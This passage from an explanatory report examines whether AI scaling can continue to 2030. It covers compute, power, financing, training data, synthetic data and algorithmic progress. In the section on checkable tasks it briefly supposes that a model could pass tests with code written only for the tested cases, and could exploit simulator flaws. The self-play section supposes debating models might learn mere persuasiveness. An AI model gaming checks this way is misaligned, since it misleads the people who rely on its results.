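Most of the money has gone on more chips, and data centres have grown to hold them. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s when it set the record in September 2024. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

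A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Companies must therefore already have started on most of the large sites that will open before late 2028, so forecasts for the next two years are more reliable than forecasts for 2030.

### Training can't outgrow the chip supply for long

If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year while the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 64% after six years, and the following year's largest run would need more than the whole supply.

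The actual starting share is lower. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, making it the largest known run when the figure was compiled. AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they could do 2 × 10^29 operations in a year, so Grok 4 took about a quarter of 1% of that. This share could double eight times before reaching about two-thirds.

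But the chip supply will limit developers long before a single training run needs every chip in the world, because they also need chips for experiments and customers, and they compete with one another. Epoch AI therefore looked at all the compute a developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip supply.

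Developers can increase training compute by running chips for longer, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power used for frontier runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year, hardly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips. The rest of the growth in training compute came largely from longer runs. If runs started at three months and doubled in length every year, they would last four years after four doublings. The chips would be out of date by the end of such a run, since developers typically stop using a chip for frontier training about four years after its release.

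Growth in the chip supply could speed up, but it has been slowing. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Electricity and places to build

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but they also do more per dollar, and both have improved at roughly the same rate. A dollar's worth of chips therefore uses about as much electricity as it did before, so power demand rises with spending on chips.

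*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that the AI-focused ones will triple their consumption. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, puts the 2030 total at about 1,000 TWh, citing the IEA's newest outlook.

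That is only about 3% of the world's electricity, so the difficulty is delivering so much power to a few places so quickly, rather than generating enough worldwide. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by the end of the decade. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has also counted 93 large "AI factories" with a total projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running at full capacity, they would use 440 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

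Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own power, usually from natural gas. But the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, and generators break down, so the IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it consumes. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. The consultancy Gartner also thinks that access to power, rather than chips, may be the limit by then (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*).

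Local opposition makes these delays worse. The IEA describes communities that push back against projects over their environmental effects and the price of electricity. The worry about prices has some basis, because a large new customer can force a utility to build power stations and lines where supply is tight, and other customers may have to share the cost. But a large customer can also lower prices where there is spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more sales. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer often builds it elsewhere, so opposition would limit total construction only if it spread to most of the places with enough power and land.

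### Chip factories and memory

TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The most advanced chip factories rely on machines that print patterns smaller than a virus, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing part of this supply chain.

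Memory was probably the main supply bottleneck in late 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. The shortage is a particular problem for companies that serve models to many users, because serving depends heavily on memory.

Tight supply is already raising the price of computing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, even though chips keep getting better value. The increase is good evidence of real demand, but it also means that a developer's extra dollars buy less additional compute than the price-performance trend suggests.

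### Can revenue pay for it?

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. The biggest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts 2026 spending at nearly $700 billion and says even this isn't enough to meet demand.

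So far, the companies have paid for much of this out of their profits. But Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund any further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. The IEA concludes that the pace of building will depend on investor sentiment, including how much investors expect AI to earn.

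Revenue at the leading developers has grown fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. It was then spending about $6 billion a quarter on compute, or $24 billion a year. By the third quarter, its quarterly compute spending had risen to nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures show that people will pay a lot for AI, but not that the cloud companies will earn back what they have spent on buildings and chips, since much of that return depends on demand several years from now.

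Analysts disagree about how seriously financing will limit growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, a technology news site, calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, which might take nearly $7 trillion of investment. Both views could be right if they concern different dates, because a successful company may easily finance next year's chips while nobody knows who would finance those needed in 2030.

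### Optimistic and sceptical readings of the years to 2030

Optimists expect more growth because it has continued through several shortages and customers want more compute than they can get. In its November figures, Epoch AI says the trends in compute, cost and hardware "appear set to continue through 2030". Sceptics argue that growth has to slow down because it takes an ever larger share of chips, power and money. Epoch AI itself wrote in its May 2026 newsletter that the scaling of compute isn't sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

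By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, roughly two-thirds of it during that year. The table below uses this total in a rough calculation of what each reading assumes. It applies three different assumptions and ignores chips that wear out. The last column shows what share of a year's worldwide AI compute the largest training run would need in 2030 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level.

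| Assumption | World AI compute at the end of 2030, compared with 2025 | Share the largest run would need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold keeps growing 2.5 times a year | About 100 times | About 7% |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level, and chips improve by 49% a year | About 20 times | About 35% |
| AI data centres use three times as much electricity, as the IEA projects, and chips do a third more per watt each year | About 12 times | About 65% |

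Under the first assumption, the fivefold trend could last until 2030, but by about 2034 it would need more than the entire supply. Under the other two, it would almost certainly end earlier, because no developer could take a third of the world's AI chips for a year while its competitors and customers also wanted them.

The first assumption also requires the most spending. If chips improve by 49% a year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year to produce 2.5 times as much computing power each year. That is close to the recent pace, but it would raise annual spending from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to about $8 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's $7 trillion and the $4 trillion that Morales reports are totals for the whole period. Unless AI speeds up economic growth enough to pay for much more, training compute will probably grow more slowly before 2030 than it has since 2020.

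The IEA's projection may be too low. AI data centres' electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the projected tripling by 2030 requires growth of only about 25% a year. The agency says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, but that it is possible after 2030 as new factories and power equipment arrive.

A slowdown would still leave developers with far more compute than they have now. Even if spending never rose above its 2026 level, the world would have about twenty times as much AI compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025.

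## Will the supply of training data run out?

Pretraining takes an enormous amount of text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Developers measure text in tokens, which average about 0.8 English words each. A 100,000-word novel is therefore about 125,000 tokens, and the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla would fill about 11 million such novels.

Larger models have needed more text because extra weights can't make up for missing examples. In the Chinchilla formula, the error from limited data is B/D^b, where D is the number of training tokens, and it doesn't shrink as the model grows. If a developer keeps to 20 tokens per weight, D = √(20C/6), where C is training compute. Data therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a fivefold increase in compute each year calls for about 2.2 times as much text.

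### How much text is there?

The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated how much human text is on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, and how much of it is useful for training:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens.
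3. Multiplying these gives about 440 trillion tokens. Each figure is uncertain, so the researchers simulated a range of values and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
4. Much of this text is of poor quality. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.
5. A model can train on the same text more than once, which they assumed could increase the effective stock up to fivefold.

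Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected it to grow by no more than 10% a year, while the largest training sets, which had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, were growing 2.4-fold a year. On these trends, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to reduce the cost of running them.

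The date isn't firm. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They then learned that training on carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than training on collections of books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm at first. Their estimate of the stock rose more than tenfold in two years, although the actual amount of text had barely grown.

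### Where the supply stands in late 2026

If training sets kept growing at the same rate after 2024, the largest now have around 60 trillion tokens, though the leading companies rarely publish the real figure. Sixty trillion is already within the range of 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens, before any repetition. This may be why 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese article on the data trade, can describe good public text as nearly used up while the forecast still points to 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, the same figure that Villalobos and colleagues used in 2022 and later raised.

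Some text is also harder to get. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes publishers who set conditions on how AI companies may use their work. The shortage is also worse in some languages than in others. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could keep the data fixed and make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. Developers have also moved much of their compute to later stages of training, which need different data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training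 a smaller model.

### Images, video and private messages

Video can teach a model things that people rarely write down, such as how a liquid pours or how hands tie a knot, which is especially useful for robots. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock at 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens. But adding both to the raw text on the indexed web would only multiply the total by about four, which is less than two years of growth at 2.4-fold a year. A frame of video also carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers need new techniques for models to learn much from it.

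Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Using this data would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy. Competing companies also control different parts of this data, so no single developer could train on all of it.

### Training on the same text again

Repetition helps because a model doesn't learn everything from a passage the first time. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common way to model this, in which each further repeat is worth less than the one before:

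effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and the total can never exceed 16 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experimental results that fit this pattern. About four passes were almost as good as new text, and gains continued to about 16 passes but had ended by 40.

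The formula wrongly implies that extra passes never do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens and found that the loss eventually rose, as the models began to memorise the text at the expense of general patterns. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the rule of four passes holds only for models of about 3 billion weights, and recommends fewer for larger ones. If that extrapolation is right, repetition will help the largest models less than Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

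### Text written by models

Models can write far more text than people can, but training on it risks what researchers call model collapse. If one passage in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a new model trained only on those passages can't learn about it, and neither can later models trained the same way. Errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes along with the facts.

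In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

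Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new collection, and in the other it trained on that collection plus all the earlier data. The table gives the loss on held-out stories.

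| Weights | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Adding data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers ran a version that replaced the old data with an equal amount of new model-written text. The smallest model still got worse, reaching 2.18. They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error. With accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that error, a factor that stays below 1.65.

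Both experiments used tiny models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the TinyStories, so even the "real" data was artificial. The result was also weaker for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a generator on pictures of faces, adding data only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) concludes that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice but that models will probably lose some rare content.

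*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this because it uses a stricter standard for avoiding collapse. It proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether error grows without limit over many generations, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether flawed synthetic data leaves a model worse than real data would have. A model can avoid the first problem and still have the second.

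Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test, described in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least with large amounts of data. Rephrased pages alone gave no advantage, and textbooks written from scratch by a model did worse than web text. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad writing. The experiment also covered only one generation of training on model-written text, so it can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

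*It's All Training* (2026), a paper by the company PleIAs and several universities, trains small models entirely on synthetic text, made by turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The models trailed Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, but trained on at least 80 times less text. They did much worse on tests of broad knowledge. The models that wrote the questions and answers had learned from trillions of tokens, so the method passes on knowledge from human text more efficiently but still depends on that text.

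### Self-play

In self-play, a program creates its own data by competing against itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, without learning from human games. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead to find better ones. The network then learned to suggest those better moves from the start, which made the next search stronger. The opponent improved at the same rate, so the games stayed difficult enough to learn from.

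Self-play avoids model collapse because the rules of the game determine the winner, regardless of the network's predictions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve in a similar way, by using extra compute to produce better answers and then training on those answers. Without such rules, models can learn the wrong thing from self-play. For example, if two copies of a model debated a question and a third picked the winner, the debaters might learn only to be persuasive.

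### Simulated and checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check is another source of data. Each attempt the model makes adds to the supply, so the supply grows with compute rather than with the amount people write. The model can also learn from its own mistakes, whereas finished human text seldom shows the mistakes made along the way. Simulators make this possible for tasks that involve acting in an environment, and AI can help write the simulators.

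Learning this way takes a lot of computation, since a 10,000-token attempt at a proof may teach the model only that the attempt failed. The checks can also be incomplete. A model might pass tests by writing code that handles only the cases tested, and an agent trained in a simulator may rely on something the simulator gets wrong. Physics simulators can be very accurate, but nobody has a comparably reliable simulator of a courtroom or an election.

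### Is data a wall, a cost or a limit?

*The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) compares human data to fossil fuel and warns that a peak in its supply could hold back AI progress. The comparison fits public text, which developers use up much faster than people write it. But the overall supply of data isn't a hard limit. The mathematical proofs of 2026 came when good public text was already scarce, and in mathematics and programming, developers can use compute to generate new training data. Genewein and colleagues also think the shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

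In fields where experts can recognise good work, getting more data is mainly a matter of money. According to 虎嗅网, buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for one record of how a real user carried out a task, and up to about 10,000 yuan if the task is complex and involves several tools. Surge AI, a large American data supplier, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. Anthropic spent far more than that, nearly $10 billion, on compute in a single quarter of 2026, so developers could afford to buy much more data. Quality is harder to guarantee. 虎嗅网 describes suppliers who label the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest.

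Paying people to write also can't replace the web as a source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Bought data has to be specialised, and suppliers look for ways to get more use out of each expert's work. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project at a New York cancer centre in which specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate at identifying patients with a particular tumour marker.

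Data remains a limit on tasks where even experts can't tell quickly whether an answer is right. This matters more for superintelligence than for AGI. Examples from good strategists might bring a model up to their level, but it needs feedback better than their judgement to go far beyond it. If strategists grade the model's business plans, it learns which plans they like, but finding out which ones would have worked may take ten years. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as unsolved. How serious it is depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

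## Has AI advanced through steady trends or a few breakthroughs?

Compute and data explain only part of AI's progress. Researchers have also found better methods, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it did ten years ago. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. Researchers measure a gain in efficiency by dividing the compute the old method needs by the compute the new one needs for the same result. If the old method takes 10^20 operations to reach a certain error and the new one takes 10^19, the gain is tenfold.

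If such gains come steadily, forecasters can extrapolate them, much as they do with chips, but past progress is a poor guide to when the next gain will arrive if gains come from a few breakthroughs.

### The estimate of a steady trend

The best-known figures for language models come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and added each model's publication date to the Chinchilla formula:

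effective N = N × e^(n × t)

effective D = D × e^(d × t)

N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a chosen starting date. The fitted constants n and d describe how quickly methods improve. A later model counts as if it had more weights and data than it did. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years.

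From this fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They extrapolated this to a total gain of around 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but warned that this was naive because nothing in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000 times. The total is also very sensitive to the rate, ranging from about 210 times if the compute needed halved every 14 months to about 3 million times if it halved every 5 months.

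Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so more compute and better methods together raised effective compute about 22 billion times. That is a little over ten orders of magnitude, six from more compute and the rest from better methods.

These results don't show that progress was steady, because the formula assumes a constant rate of improvement and would fit a smooth curve even to a history of sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues did test whether the rate had changed once, trying different years as the dividing point. They estimated much faster progress after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, than before it. But other dividing years made little difference, and data from before 2017 are sparse, so they didn't regard this as strong evidence of a sudden acceleration.

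### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. The team, mostly at MIT, has revised the study since releasing it in November 2025. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

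| Modern feature | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| A newer version of the simple function inside each unit | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the step size | Less than 1.05× |

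The changes saved less compute together than their separate gains implied. The team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. If the separate gains had multiplied, the transformer would have needed 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

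Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so this swap would overstate how much better the modern engine is. Similarly, when an older part replaces one part of a modern transformer, the drop in performance reflects both how much worse the old part is and how badly it fits the new design.

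Even with generous allowances for inventions the team didn't test, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold. That is far short of 22,000-fold, so the team looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each family. Ten times more compute cut the transformer's removable error by 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%. By contrast, replacing several newer parts of the transformer with versions from around 2017 hardly changed how quickly its error fell as compute grew.

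The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated that, at that scale, an LSTM would need 3,360 times as much compute to match a modern model. They divided the gain as follows.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's correction of the balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
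| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. Dividing 352 by 3,360 would give the transformer 10% of the credit and the other two changes about 0.1% each, leaving nearly 90% unassigned. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 2.55 + 0.57 = 3.12 of the 3.53, or 88%.

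Most of "everything else" is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. That estimate comes from earlier studies. The 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that the team set out to explain. The team suggests that better data, other inventions or errors in its own extrapolation may account for the gap.

### Why the largest gains depend on scale

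The transformer was a single invention, but most of its benefit came later, as training compute grew. Its error falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows with larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that advantage at about 8 times for a run of 10^15 operations and 77 times at 2017 compute levels. On their fitted curves, each further tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the advantage.

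The benefit of the Chinchilla correction similarly grew with scale. OpenAI's earlier advice was to put more of any extra compute into model size than was optimal. At the scale of OpenAI's original experiments, the old and new recipes gave nearly the same result. But each tenfold increase in compute moved the old recipe further from the best balance between model size and training data, so it wasted more compute as models grew.

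Trends and breakthroughs are therefore hard to separate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, while their models kept growing. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the method used by Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

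Whether AI appears to progress at all can depend on the starting point chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to rise by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Some forecasts treat better algorithms and more compute as separate trends. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply annual gains of 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms, then round the result down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Treating the trends separately is a problem if some of the gain from algorithms appears only because training runs keep getting larger, because a slowdown in compute would then reduce that gain too.

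Scale also affects who benefits and how easily researchers can spot a breakthrough. At 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may give a total gain of only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over the same period. A new method that helps only large models may look mediocre in a small-scale test, or even worse than the old one. Its inventors might abandon it before anyone tries it at the scale where it works.

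### How far to trust the extrapolation

The reconstruction depends on very small models. At 40 training tokens per weight, the largest transformer would have taken about 2 × 10^17 operations to train. The 2023 comparison assumes around 65,000 times as much computation, so a small mistake in the slope of either curve greatly changes the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues held the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

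The LSTM curve is probably less reliable than the transformer curve. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The transformer's error also fell more slowly with compute than it did in the Chinchilla experiments, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

The figure of 3.7 for Chinchilla comes from a formula, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that developers followed OpenAI's advice, but for many models nobody outside the company that built them knows whether they did. It also uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, it gives about 2.4. The transformer would then get more of the credit, but the combined share would stay at 88%.

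The broad conclusion is more certain than the exact numbers, because the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team tested different slopes. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out experiments on data quality, so it can't show that architecture mattered most to AI progress as a whole.

### The case for many small improvements

Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, that efficiency gains came largely from "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite a 2023 survey by Ding and colleagues. A statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues also seems to support this view. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% confidence interval: 3.3 to 45.7), which is only about 20% of a 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

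The estimates for the transformer, 20% and 72%, differ partly because of how the researchers modelled it. Ho's formula lets the transformer's advantage grow only slightly with scale, from 6.6 times at 10^22 operations to 7.2 times at 10^25. If the advantage really grows much faster, the formula counts the rest as progress over time, which looks like the result of many small improvements. Gundlach's experiments are better suited to detecting faster growth, although only at small scales.

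People who train the largest models report constantly finding improvements. In a 2025 essay quoted by Byrnes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and very occasionally 10 times. He guessed that these combined to give about a fourfold gain each year.

Byrnes, who admits he has no experience training language models, thinks this is far too high. Fourfold annual growth would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have produced perhaps a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year.

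Some of the disagreement may come from counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. This makes the larger system 1.5 times faster, but anyone who already assumed the new chips would run at 60% would count that gain twice by adding it separately. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can run above 100% of its top speed.

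Better data are harder to dismiss. *nanochat*, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

- cheaper hardware, 6 times;
- improvements to the learning method, 5 times;
- software that uses the chips better, 2.5 times;
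- better training data, 8 times.

These factors multiply to 600, though Byrnes offers them only as a plausible guess. Leaving hardware aside, the gain was about a hundredfold. GPT-2 and nanochat are both transformers, so this gain came without a new architecture as important as the transformer. Gundlach's team would have missed much of it because they measured how well models predict text and didn't compare training datasets.

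The evidence therefore suggests that AI has advanced through both steady trends and breakthroughs. Much of the measured gain in predicting text probably came from one change of architecture, which helped more as compute grew. Gains in useful skills seem to have come more from gradual work, especially on data.

### How reasoning models changed the trend

Reasoning models are a recent example of one method that seems to have changed the pace of progress. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over two years, that is a gain of 28 points instead of 12. By comparison, the two highest-scoring models in September 2026 were only two points apart.

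Epoch AI has described reasoning as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although reasoning models cost much more to run. At the recent pace, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months.

But scores have kept rising at the faster rate, whereas a single tenfold gain would normally raise them once before progress returned to its old pace. This is probably because reasoning gave developers new ways to scale, by using more compute for reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each problem. If so, the breakthrough started a new trend that depends on compute, as the old one did.

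The comparison may exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Companies have put much of their effort into reasoning models since 2024, so models without reasoning may have improved more slowly partly because they received less attention. Reasoning also helps most with problems that have a clear answer, which are common in benchmarks. Two years of data can't show how long the faster pace will last.

### What researchers think has mattered

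Surveys have also compared the causes of progress. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers how much less AI would have progressed if the previous decade had seen half as much of one input, such as funding. For hardware, it asked them to suppose that costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions. The table gives the median answers.

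| Input reduced by half | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of hardware | 50% | 60% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Effort put into training data | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

The 2022 figures add up to 220%, which is possible because the inputs overlap. For example, funding pays for hardware and researchers, so halving funding would reduce both.

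In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers and asked some of them similar questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Hardware again ranked as the most important input, and algorithms had fallen to the bottom alongside researcher effort, but the differences were modest. Grace and colleagues concluded that the fairly even answers were evidence against the common idea that AI progress comes mainly from cheap computing.

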